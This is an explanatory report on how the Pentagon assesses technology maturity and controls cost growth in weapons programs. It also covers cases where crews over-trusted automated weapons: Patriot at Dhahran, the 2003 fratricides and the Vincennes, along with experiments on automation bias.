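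In December 2024 Congress changed the title of this section of the law from "certification required before" Milestone B approval to "factors to be considered before" it, according to govinfo. The new title suggests that officials now have more discretion. A separate provision, the U.S. Code's *Independent technical risk assessments*, still requires the defense secretary to conduct or approve an independent assessment before Milestone B that identifies any critical technologies not yet successfully demonstrated in a relevant environment. A service may therefore be able to proceed with an immature technology, but it should know that the technology is immature.

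### GAO's five steps

GAO's 2020 guide, written with advice from more than 180 experts, divides a readiness assessment into five steps. In the first, the program manager drafts a plan that covers the purpose, the schedule, the evidence required and how to handle disagreements. A team of assessors then reviews the plan. GAO suggests a team of three to five experts from outside the program, who should sign statements of independence.

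The second step is to decide which technologies are critical. A technology is critical if the weapon needs it to meet its requirements and it is either new or used in a new way. Assessors usually start from a breakdown of the weapon into its parts and apply this test to each one. They should record why they included or left out each technology.

Programs often leave critical technologies off the list to be assessed because familiar technologies seem safe. The Army did not identify every critical technology in its Crusader howitzer, partly because it had long experience with some of them. GAO also found that the Navy had left several technologies off the list for its Columbia-class submarines, a 12-boat program costing $126 billion. Technologies left off the list are not scored, so a program can look more mature than it is even if every score is correct.

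In the third step, the assessors examine test reports, interview the people who ran the tests and score each technology. If the evidence is insufficient, they ask for more or decline to score the technology. The fourth step is a written report that cites the evidence. Managers check its facts and respond in writing, and anyone who disagrees with a score must give evidence.

The fifth step is to use the report. If a technology is immature, the program can switch to a backup or write a plan and budget for maturing it. It should also revise its estimates of cost, schedule and risk. GAO calls it unacceptable to find that a technology is immature and simply assume it will mature on time. Officials have to act soon, because experts think a score stays valid for only one to six months, depending on how quickly the technology changes.

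### What the scores leave out

The scale is ordinal, so it ranks technologies without measuring the distances between them. Moving from level 6 to level 7 may take a very different amount of work from moving from 3 to 4. Averages are therefore misleading. Suppose four technologies score 8 and a fifth scores 3. The average is 7, which appears to meet GAO's standard, but the weapon cannot work until the fifth technology does. GAO tells assessors to give a group of technologies its lowest score instead. Other methods are meant to estimate how much the remaining work will cost, how long it will take and how likely it is to fail.

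Assessors also score technologies one at a time, but mature parts may not work together. The Sergeant York gun combined parts that had been proven separately but not together. Large systems have many more connections to check. FCS's 44 critical technologies formed 946 possible pairs, though engineers would not have needed to connect them all.

Many experts reply that the higher technology readiness levels already cover integration, because engineers must demonstrate the technology as part of a system. Others want a separate measure. In 2006 researchers at the Stevens Institute of Technology proposed combining technology readiness levels with integration readiness levels, which score how well each connection between technologies works, into a single score for the whole system. Scoring the connections is useful because it makes assessors look at them. The single score is harder to interpret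 because the calculation treats ordinal levels as measured quantities. GAO says some programs have used the method successfully, but it has a much shorter record than the original scale.

Software fits the scale less well than hardware. Assessors can judge the software inside a radio partly by watching the radio work, but a program that runs by itself has no physical properties to observe. Old code can also count as a new technology if engineers use it for a different purpose, and planners often don't consider software early enough to assess it. GAO's guide lists separate evidence for software at each level. Experts recommend putting a software engineer on the assessment team and agreeing in advance on what counts as proof. Researchers have also proposed readiness levels specifically for machine learning.

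A readiness level does not measure how well a weapon will perform against an enemy who changes tactics. The Sparrow missile was a finished weapon that crews had fired many times, but it did badly against enemy fighters over Vietnam. A high score applies to the conditions in which the technology was tested. If the enemy or the mission changes, assessors should score the technology again. GAO's guide treats an old technology in a new environment as potentially critical for the same reason.

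The people who supply the evidence for a maturity rating often want it to be high. GAO heard anecdotal reports that program managers and developers had influenced ratings because of budget or schedule pressure. Contractors may be especially optimistic before they win a contract. Even honest assessors can disagree, because organizations define terms such as "relevant environment" differently.

Independent assessors are the main remedy, but they are only partly independent. The program manager often recruits them and supplies most of their evidence, and in a narrow field few experts may be unconnected to the program. GAO suggests an independent review board for such cases. Written reasons and dissents also help because outsiders can check them later. A report that names the test, the prototype and the conditions is much easier to challenge than a score of 6 alone.

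### Immature technologies on the faster route

The demonstration rule covers major defense acquisition programs, which by law exclude programs in the middle tier of acquisition (MTA). GAO reported in July 2026 that 18 of 40 MTA programs, or 45 percent, had begun with immature technologies between 2018 and 2025. It counted a technology as immature at level 6 or below, except on satellites, where level 6 counted as mature because realistic tests in space are difficult. Some of these programs might therefore have met the weaker standard for major programs, but others started with technologies at level 3 or 4, well below it.

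The scores may understate the problem, because 11 programs had started since 2018 without identifying any critical technologies. One was the Army's XM30 infantry combat vehicle. The Army didn't identify the vehicle's critical technologies until seven years after putting it on the MTA route, and several turned out to be immature.

Programs on this route are supposed to finish within five years, but seven of eight still on it had technologies that remained immature. The program to replace the B-52 bomber's engines has moved to the slower route and is now expected to deliver an initial capability 14 years after it began. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter started with critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. This comparison exaggerates the effect of maturity because the F-15EX updates a fighter that had been in service for decades.

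Starting with an immature technology did not necessarily break the rules. The Pentagon's policy says the MTA route is not for programs that focus mainly on developing technology, but it lets programs use the route to mature a capability and sets no minimum readiness level. A prototype can also be a sensible way to find out whether an idea works. Problems arise when the department plans to field the result in five years and several of the technologies it needs are still at level 3 or 4.

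GAO recommended that programs on the faster route start with mature technologies or develop immature ones separately, and the department agreed. But GAO also found that many programs use the route because they have no other way to make a technology ready for use in a weapon. Research organizations had the same difficulty in 1999, when their funding usually stopped at about level 5. A stricter entry requirement would therefore work only if the department also funded the demonstrations needed to meet it.

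## Did changes to contracts and approvals curb overpromising?

In 1969, Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard changed how the Pentagon approved and contracted for weapons, which probably curbed overpromising. Programs approved over the next decade had about half the average cost growth of those approved just before. Later reforms, up to 2009, had no measurable effect on cost growth, and it is too early to judge the latest round. Most of these later reforms left in place the main reason to overpromise, which is that a program is more likely to be funded if it looks cheap and capable.

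### Fly before you buy

In the 1960s the Pentagon preferred a contract called total package procurement. Companies bid a fixed price to develop a weapon, produce it and often help maintain it. They based their bids on at most six months of engineering work, so the winner promised a production price for a weapon nobody had built.

Packard ruled out these contracts for complex new weapons, as McNicol (2018) explains in *Have Changes in Acquisition Policy Influenced Cost Growth of Major Defense Acquisition Programs?* His "fly before you buy" policy encouraged, but did not require, programs to test a prototype before committing to full development. Senior officials also had to approve a major program before it developed its technologies, before it began full engineering development, and before it entered full-rate production.

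When officials compare only written proposals, the boldest may win. Exaggeration is easier to catch when companies have to fly prototypes against each other, but a prototype tests only the technologies built into it. Lockheed Martin won the F-35 fighter contract in 2001 after flying a demonstrator aircraft in competition with Boeing's. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2017), the agency had already warned in 2001 that technologies critical to the finished fighter's performance were immature.

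Packard returned to the subject in 1985, when President Reagan chose him to lead a commission on defense management. The Packard Commission again recommended prototypes. It also recommended putting a single senior official in charge of buying weapons, and Congress created that post in 1986. The commission also wanted Congress to authorize money for a whole phase of a program instead of one year at a time, so that managers would have to win fewer budget fights. Congress did this for only four programs.

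### Independent estimates and the breach rule

McNicol (2022), in *Root Causes of Cost Growth in Major Defense Acquisition Programs (Revised)*, describes three ways a program manager can make a weapon look cheaper without changing it. The manager can underestimate something that drives the cost, such as an aircraft's weight, assume that the Pentagon will buy more each year than its budget is likely to allow, or count on large savings from a new method, such as computer-aided design. Reviewers may doubt such assumptions but can seldom disprove them.

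Independent cost estimates are the usual defense against overpromising, because analysts outside the program choose their own assumptions. But the official who approves the program can ignore them. McNicol and colleagues located both the military service's estimate and the independent one for 25 programs approved between 1985 and 1998. Cost became an issue in only eight of the reviews. The approving official accepted the service's figure in five of those, used it for a restructured program in another, and relied wholly or partly on the independent figure in two. In the other 17 reviews, the two estimates may have been close.

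The Nunn-McCurdy rule, named after the two members of Congress who proposed it in the early 1980s, penalizes low estimates after the fact. The Pentagon must notify Congress if a major weapon's unit cost rises 15 percent above the current official estimate or 30 percent above the original one. If the increase reaches 25 percent over the current estimate or 50 percent over the original, the department must cancel the program unless the defense secretary certifies that it should continue and takes other steps, such as restructuring it. Because the rule also compares costs with the original estimate, the Pentagon can't avoid it by repeatedly raising the current one. For example, if a weapon's estimated unit cost was originally $100 million and is now $130 million, it reaches the higher threshold at $150 million, which is 50 percent above the original estimate.

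The threat of cancellation is not very credible, because a program usually breaches the rule after years of spending, when the weapon it is meant to replace has aged even further. The F-35 breached the rule in 2010 and survived. The Air Force's Sentinel nuclear missile breached it in 2024, and the service is restructuring the program. Sentinel's estimated cost had risen by nearly $35 billion to more than $129 billion, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026). The rule can still force the Pentagon to make a more realistic estimate. After the Pentagon restructured the F-35 program and set a new baseline in 2012, estimated costs stayed fairly stable for several years.

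The Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009 strengthened the independent estimators by creating a director of cost assessment. It also required the Pentagon to find the root cause whenever a program's unit cost grew by at least 50 percent. Over the next five years, analysts published studies of 14 programs. They often identified an immediate cause, such as an unrealistic schedule, but McNicol notes that they could rarely explain why officials had accepted it.

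Outside checks are useful for more than cost estimates. The program office for a new Army air-defense missile made its own assessment and found some critical technologies less mature than the contractors had reported, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026).

### Fixed-price and cost-plus contracts

Suppose a company expects to develop a missile for $100 million, but the work costs $150 million. Under a cost-plus contract with an $8 million fee, the Pentagon pays $158 million. Under a fixed-price contract for $108 million, the Pentagon pays only that amount, and the company loses $42 million.

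A fixed price should discourage low bids, but only if the company can estimate the cost and expects the Pentagon to hold it to the price. A company that badly wants the contract may bid low and hope to renegotiate later. A cost-plus contract suits uncertain work better, and Packard preferred it for weapons that needed a lot of development, but it gives the company less reason to save money.

Total package procurement has a poor record. McNicol found that unit costs grew by an average of 86 percent in ten programs that used it, and by at least 50 percent in nine of them. Six programs with fixed-price development contracts did not show the high cost growth that many people expect from such contracts, but officials had approved five of them when budgets were generous, which may explain why. The evidence is stronger against setting a production price too early than against fixed prices in general.

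In the 1990s the Pentagon tried giving contractors more freedom instead. It told them what a system should achieve, let them decide how, and reduced its own supervision. Officials included the expected savings in the cost estimates, but the savings never appeared. Five of the six programs had high cost growth, and the Pentagon canceled the sixth.

A bonus for on-time delivery can fail if it also rewards late delivery. The F-35 program paid contractors hundreds of millions of dollars in fees meant to encourage on-time delivery, but a contractor could still earn part of the fee for an aircraft delivered up to 60 days late. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) found that all 110 aircraft Lockheed Martin delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days.

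### How concurrency locked in the F-35's buyers

Concurrency means producing a weapon while still developing and testing it, which is supposed to save time. But when testers find a fault in an aircraft, the ones already built have it too. If the repair costs $5 million per aircraft, fixing the fault costs $250 million after 50 deliveries and $1.25 billion after 250.

In 2006 GAO criticized the Pentagon's plan to start producing the F-35 the next year with less than 1 percent of testing complete. It recommended waiting until flight tests showed that the aircraft worked. The Pentagon partly agreed but did not wait, because it considered the risk appropriate. In 2007 it rejected GAO's proposal to buy no more than 24 aircraft a year until testing was further along. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* later reported a plan to buy 289 aircraft for $57.8 billion before developmental flight testing ended.

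| | 2001 plan | 2012 plan | Later result or estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft | 2,866 | 2,457 | 2,470 |
| Total acquisition cost | $233 billion | $396 billion | $485 billion |
| Cost per aircraft | $81 million | $161 million | about $196 million |
| First combat-ready aircraft | 2010–2012 | no date set | 2015 |
| Full-rate production | 2012 | 2019 | 2024 |

The costs include inflation, and part of the latest increase pays for upgrades that were not in the 2001 plan. GAO blames much of the earlier growth on overlapping development with production and on starting development with too little knowledge, but the totals do not show how much each contributed.

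Retrofits were a fairly small part of the F-35's cost. James Drew reported in Flightglobal that the Pentagon estimated it would take $1.69 billion to fix early aircraft, including $500 million for faults that testers had not yet found. A year later, Inside Defense reported an estimate of $1.76 billion. That is less than half of one percent of the program's cost. Delay was more expensive, with the services spending about $8 billion to extend the life of older aircraft and buy others because the F-35 was late.

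Concurrency also made the F-35 harder to abandon. By the end of 2016 the Pentagon had awarded contracts for 285 aircraft, 68 of them for other countries, before finishing development. Meanwhile, the fighters the F-35 was meant to replace were getting older. Officials could still slow the program, and between 2001 and 2012 they postponed buying 1,381 aircraft, which left fewer to retrofit. But as production continued, a bad test result became less likely to change the decision to buy. Defense One (2022) reported that the Pentagon was still buying up to 152 aircraft a year without having finished operational testing.

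### Did cost growth fall?

McNicol's two papers provide the best statistical evidence on the reforms. He works at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that advises the Pentagon, and was previously a senior official in the Pentagon office that analyzed its programs. He studied 156 programs that officials approved for full development between 1965 and 2009 and that ended by 2016. For each, he compared the unit cost promised at approval with the final unit cost, adjusting for inflation and for changes in the number bought.

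Average cost growth was 74 percent for programs approved from 1965 to 1969 and 37 percent for those approved in the decade or so after Packard's reforms. Budgets were tight in both periods, so more generous funding does not explain the drop. But the first group had only 16 programs, and four of them used total package procurement, so much of the improvement may have come from abandoning that one bad kind of contract. McNicol also found that Packard's reforms mainly made extreme overruns rarer and did little to change cost growth in a typical program.

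Researchers have disagreed about this result. Dews and colleagues found in 1979 that Packard's reforms had reduced cost growth, but Drezner and colleagues found in 1993 that the effect disappeared once they accounted for how long programs lasted. McNicol found the effect again using a statistical model that accounts for duration, budget conditions and each program's priority. He also found no significant difference among the five reform periods that followed 1969, even though the Pentagon made many further changes.

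Some of the later reforms may still have helped, since each period combined many changes and some may have offset others. In a simpler analysis, cost growth fell by about 0.4 percentage points a year, which would total about 16 points over four decades. McNicol therefore concludes that cost growth did not rise after 1970 and may have declined modestly.

Relaxing the rules did not help either. In the late 1980s Congress exempted a group of programs from many Pentagon regulations, and their unit costs grew by an average of 49 percent, compared with 20 percent for all programs approved in the same budget boom. The Pentagon also used flexible agreements that avoid many purchasing rules. RAND researchers judged these favorably overall, but the seven largest did poorly. Costs grew sharply on two, the Pentagon canceled one and cut another short, and three never reached full development. These groups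 are too small to show that the regulations kept costs down, but their results don't support the idea that the regulations were the main problem.

### How much do budgets explain?

Budget conditions made a large difference, as McNicol's averages show.

| Budget cycle | Cost growth if approved in lean years | Cost growth if approved in generous years |
|---|---|---|
| 1965–1986 | 46% | 18% |
| 1987–2009 | 37% | 2% |

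McNicol's model supports the idea that competition for money encourages optimistic estimates. Other things being equal, cost growth was 23 percentage points lower for programs approved in years when budgets were generous, and 16 points lower for weapons central to a service's main missions, which had less trouble getting money. Neither result is certain, since a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time if there were no real effect. The model explains only about a quarter of the variation in cost growth between programs.

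Some of the cost growth after lean years doesn't come from overpromising. A service may begin with a modest weapon and add improvements when money returns, so the extra money buys a better weapon. Unpublished Pentagon data suggest that unrealistic initial plans caused about 55 percent of the cost growth in programs approved in lean years, but McNicol's own model suggests just under a third.

Senior officials may also know that an estimate is too low and accept it anyway. When there isn't enough money for all the weapons the services want, officials can cancel programs, delay them or settle for weaker ones, but accepting an optimistic estimate lets them postpone that choice. Later the Pentagon often has to buy fewer weapons each year, which makes each one more expensive. McNicol estimates that cost growth not caused by deliberate improvements is equivalent to a 2 to 8 percent tax on all major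 programs.

Cost growth is only one sign of overpromising, because a weapon can stay within its budget and still do less than its makers promised. McNicol's data also end too early to judge the 2009 act. His 2018 paper cites a 2016 Pentagon report that found less growth in development costs than expected for years of tight budgets. That finding is encouraging, but the Pentagon was assessing its own programs.

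### Smaller steps and staged money

More recently, the expected time for a major program to deliver its first usable capability rose by 18 months in 2025 alone and is now more than 12 years. In a June 2026 report, GAO attributes much of the waste in these programs to an approach it calls "fail slow." Officials sign large contracts early, partly to keep the money from going to another program, and then measure progress by how much they have spent.

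OCX, the Space Force's new ground control system for GPS satellites, is an extreme case. The Space Force canceled it in April 2026, after more than 13 years and more than $7 billion, because it doubted that OCX could deliver enough in time. The Space Force will instead improve the old control system, which cannot make full use of some of the most advanced features of satellites already in orbit.

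The Army's augmented-reality headset, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), failed after a quicker start. The Army has tried three versions since 2018 in a program estimated to cost $1.8 billion. It produced nearly 10,000 headsets of the first two versions, but they did not meet soldiers' needs. The Army is putting them in storage, though it may use some for testing, and plans to start again with a new program.

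GAO wants the Pentagon to copy successful companies by delivering a basic but useful version of a product first and adding features as they become ready. At least every six months, managers would reconsider what users need, what the product should do, what it is worth and when it can be ready. They would release the largest sums only after showing that the design for the basic version works, and they would stop or change projects that no longer made sense.

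Suppose a $1 billion program has a one-in-three chance of a fatal flaw, which a $100 million prototype would reveal. If the department commits the full amount at the start, its expected loss is about $333 million. If it waits for the prototype, the expected loss is about $33 million.

The approach is harder to apply to a warship than to a phone, because even a basic warship takes years to build. But the Navy could at least finish a design before ordering several ships. It committed more than $3.4 billion to six new frigates before completing their basic and functional design, and in November 2025 it stopped work on four of them. Managers would still risk losing money by reporting problems. The Pentagon has carried out almost none of GAO's recommendations on this approach, so the approach's effect on major weapons is largely untested.

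### Is slow fielding more dangerous?

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth began overhauling weapons buying in November 2025. Military Times (2026) reported that he abolished the Pentagon's central system for setting weapon requirements, ordered each military department to review its own process, and called speed "our organizing principle." Congress then gave the new portfolio executives the power to change or end programs and told them to develop weapons in repeated cycles.

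Supporters of faster fielding have a serious argument. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says the Pentagon has spent too much on long development projects and too little on weapons it can use soon, leaving its forces smaller, older and less capable than at any time in recent history. Delays also cost money. For example, the Air Force still has to maintain 40- or 50-year-old tankers because their replacement is late. The middle tier of acquisition (MTA) was supposed to shorten such waits.

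The testers' worry that the services will use the MTA to avoid tests has some basis, because in February 2026 DOT&E's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 MTA efforts. Some of the others may be too small to need its oversight, and a service's own testers may examine them. The MTA has also not reliably produced weapons quickly. GAO reviewed seven former MTA programs that had started with immature technologies and found that none was ready for production or fielding when its MTA effort ended.

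Both sides can be right, because a program's speed does not determine whether it tests weapons before buying them. The F-35 took many years longer than planned, yet the Pentagon bought hundreds before operational testing was complete. IVAS used the faster route, and the Army bought thousands of headsets that soldiers could not use in combat. If the Army had tested 100 headsets with soldiers, fixed the faults and tested 100 more, two failed versions would have left it with 200 unwanted headsets rather than thousands.

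The overhaul includes elements of both approaches. According to GAO, the Pentagon's new strategy calls for plans to mature the technologies in MTA programs and for experiments with systems as close to the real model as possible. It also calls for test plans that vary with a program's size and type, which could remove unnecessary tests or essential ones. GAO said in June 2026 that it was too soon to see results.

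Blume (2026), a former director of the Pentagon's cost-assessment office, argues that the people who buy weapons need a break from constant reform to get their work done. McNicol's results offer some support, since decades of frequent changes produced little measurable improvement. But a pause would also preserve the current incentives to overpromise.

In an emergency, it may be reasonable to send troops a weapon before testing is finished, especially if the alternative is no weapon. Commanders would need to know what the tests had not covered, and the Pentagon could limit the first order until it had results from the field.

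## What went wrong when crews relied on automated weapons?

Crews and commanders have relied too much on automated weapons already in service, either because nobody told them the weapons' limits or because they were trained to trust them. In 1991 a Patriot air-defense battery failed to track a Scud missile because its computer had been running for too long. In 2003 Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft after false reports of enemy missiles. The crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* made nearly the opposite mistake in 1988. They shot down an airliner after crew members reported that it was descending toward them, although the ship's instruments correctly showed it climbing.

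### A clock error at Dhahran

The Army designed Patriot to defend against Soviet aircraft in Europe, where batteries would move often to avoid detection and operate for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf War, batteries generally stayed put to protect cities and bases. By February 25, 1991, the battery guarding the air base at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced its failure that day to how its computer handled time.

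When Patriot's radar detects an object, the computer predicts where the object should appear next. It then processes only the radar signals from the range gate, an area around that point. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time of its last detection, so an error in that time puts the range gate in the wrong place.

The clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, which the computer converted to seconds by, in effect, multiplying by one tenth. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, because the digits go on forever. Patriot's computer kept only 24 binary digits, and cutting off the rest lost about 0.000000095 seconds for every tenth of a second. Over 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, the loss adds up to about 0.34 seconds. At roughly 2,000 meters per second, the speed GAO's figures imply, a Scud travels nearly 700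 meters in that time.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in the range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Army had a warning two weeks earlier, on February 11, when its Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent. Because the error grows in proportion to running time, a battery would reach that point after about 20 hours. The project office did not do that calculation. Its officials thought the Israeli case was unusual and assumed that other crews did not run their systems for eight hours at a time.

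Army officials corrected the Patriot's software and released the new version on February 16. Five days later they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but they did not say how long was too long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after a Scud hit a barracks there and killed 28 American soldiers.

A more specific warning would probably have been enough. Restarting the computer reset its clock to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds, so a battery that did this every eight hours would have been out of action for less than five minutes a day.

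The crew could hardly have prevented the failure by being more skeptical, because nobody had told them when the error became dangerous. It was officials who relied too much on Patriot, by assuming that crews were using it as its designers had intended. They could have asked crews how long their systems had been running. American commanders had also refused to attach portable data recorders to their Patriots, fearing that the recorders might shut the system down. The worry was understandable during a war, but the Israelis used recorders, and the Army learned of the problem from the Israeli data.

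### The friendly aircraft of 2003

The Army left the Gulf War confident in Patriot, although GAO found that key documents did not support the Patriot project manager's claim of success against 70 percent of Scuds. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, thinks this confidence led to complacency. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode it cannot fire until an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

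The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly, and early studies found its automatic mode too brittle for use against aircraft. The Army initially told crews not to use it. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode against Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army kept using it afterward.

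Early on March 23, 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both men aboard. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the official inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot battery's display showed the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and the rules allowed them to do so in self-defense.

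The Patriot system classified the Tornado as a missile partly because of the aircraft's flight path. The system's criteria covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The aircraft also failed to identify itself. Military aircraft carry equipment called identification friend or foe (IFF), which replies automatically to a radio signal. The Tornado's encrypted IFF was not working, probably because of a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could not try the simpler, unencrypted codes because nobody had loaded them. It was still waiting for much of its communications equipment to arrive from the United States and could reach its headquarters only through a neighboring battery.

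If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system." Their exercises had not focused on false alarms.

Soon afterward, Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 fighter after commanders had tried to prevent another such mistake. According to Hawley, they left Patriot in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby so that they would get a second look before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile on the display. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the batteries should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found the F/A-18 and destroyed it,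 killing the pilot.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair and doubts that the launch crew knew they had fired at an aircraft. The officer's mistake is also understandable, because "ready" had a different meaning for a system in automatic mode than it did in ordinary speech.

### Why the same error rate can be safe in one war and deadly in another

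The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and found three main shortfalls. Encrypted IFF had worked very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defense systems did not share enough information, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone." The Army had also set Patriot up as if it faced a heavy missile attack, with the system running largely automatically and operators trained to trust its software.

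Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had recognized every real missile and mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised nine true alarms and about four false ones. Nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong. With 1,000 enemy missiles and the same number of friendly flights, the four false alarms would have been less than half a percent of all alarms.

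The rates in this example are invented, but Hawley's count of real engagements is similar. Two of the 11 destroyed a friendly aircraft. A crew that had learned to trust Patriot in exercises full of enemy missiles would have had little reason to expect that.

Patriot also did what the Army had sent it to do. The Defense Science Board called its missile defense a substantial success, judging eight of the nine engagements of ballistic missiles successful and the ninth probably successful. The crews were right to rely on Patriot against ballistic missiles, but they went too far when they also trusted alarms that a friendly aircraft or radar interference could set off.

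### Crews as supervisors

After these losses, the general in charge of the Army's air-defense center asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley, who led the Army's study of the problem, thinks people are bad at this kind of work however hard they try. Someone who only watches a machine gets less practice at doing its job. When something goes wrong, that person must work out what is happening and then decide whether to intervene, often in seconds.

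People who supervise automation may need more training than people who do the work themselves. According to Hawley, the Army instead reduced the training and experience of its Patriot crews after 1991. Much of the remaining training consisted of rote drills, which taught crews to follow a procedure but not to recognize when it was wrong.

Hawley had warned of these problems in a 1992 working paper. A member of the team that investigated the 2003 losses said the paper had "predicted everything that happened." That is probably generous, because a general warning about complacency is likely to come true eventually. Hawley acknowledges that specialists can predict what kinds of errors crews will make much better than when or how often. But his diagnosis has other support, since the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticized how the Army had trained crews to trust the system.

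### The *Vincennes* and the altitude display

On July 3, 1988, the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran also used for military aircraft. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

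The ship carried Aegis, an automated system that combines radar with computers and displays. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that Aegis had worked as designed and had recorded accurate data, which showed the airliner climbing steadily. In the last minute or so, however, a crew member repeatedly reported that it was losing altitude, though that person's own display would have shown it climbing. Three others supported the report, perhaps after hearing it.

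A medical team suggested scenario fulfillment as an explanation, in which people who expect an event reject information that does not fit it. The crew had heard warnings of an Iranian attack around July 4 and believed that the aircraft was an F-14. That belief came partly from a military IFF signal that an operator received once and nobody received again. The airliner did not send that signal. The operator had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the equipment did not follow a moving target unless someone adjusted it by hand.

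A sailor also looked for the flight in a published schedule but did not find it. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark control room, a time zone difference and the flight's late departure.

Captain Will Rogers was busy with the gunboats and depended on what his officers told him. He decided to fire only seven minutes and five seconds after the airliner was first detected. The large screens in front of him could show an aircraft's position, course and speed, but not its altitude. The officer advising him on air threats could have checked the altitude on a nearby console but accepted the spoken reports.

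Senior officers disagreed about how much the mistake mattered. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, thought the last report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it had decided the outcome, because the aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading for the ship and had not answered warnings. Crowe's reasons explain why Rogers was worried before he heard about the altitude, but they do not show that Rogers would have fired if he had known the aircraft was climbing.

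*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that in this case Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The official investigation contradicts this. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft, and that people still had to make that judgment.

The crew would still have done better to trust the altitude reading. But trusting everything on the display would not have saved the airliner, because they had also entered it in the system as an F-14. They needed to trust the altitude reading while doubting the F-14 label, which is what Lee and See mean by specific trust.

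### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over evidence against it. It can lead people to act on a machine's bad advice, or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than one's own judgment.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people respond to advice, using roughly 1,000 adults from each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with only seven or ten seconds to answer and some of the aircraft's features hidden.

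In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The advice supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either well tested or still in testing. In fact, the researchers randomly chose whether the advice was right or wrong.

People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answers on an algorithm's advice. The researchers measured familiarity, knowledge and experience both separately and together. Their model gives these estimates of how often people switched.

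| AI background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret the curve as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject become overconfident. On this view, beginners know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to recognize its limits.

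The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because some people switched from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. The researchers did not assign people their AI background, so other differences between participants may explain part of the result. Only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly, so the study included few real experts.

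A later experiment separated good advice from bad. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They analyzed the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the advice against the picture.

Cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9 percent of all trials, and the civilians did so in 9 percent. These figures include trials in which the advice was right. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, AI background and skill at the task, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was described as well tested, while the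 description made almost no difference to the civilians.

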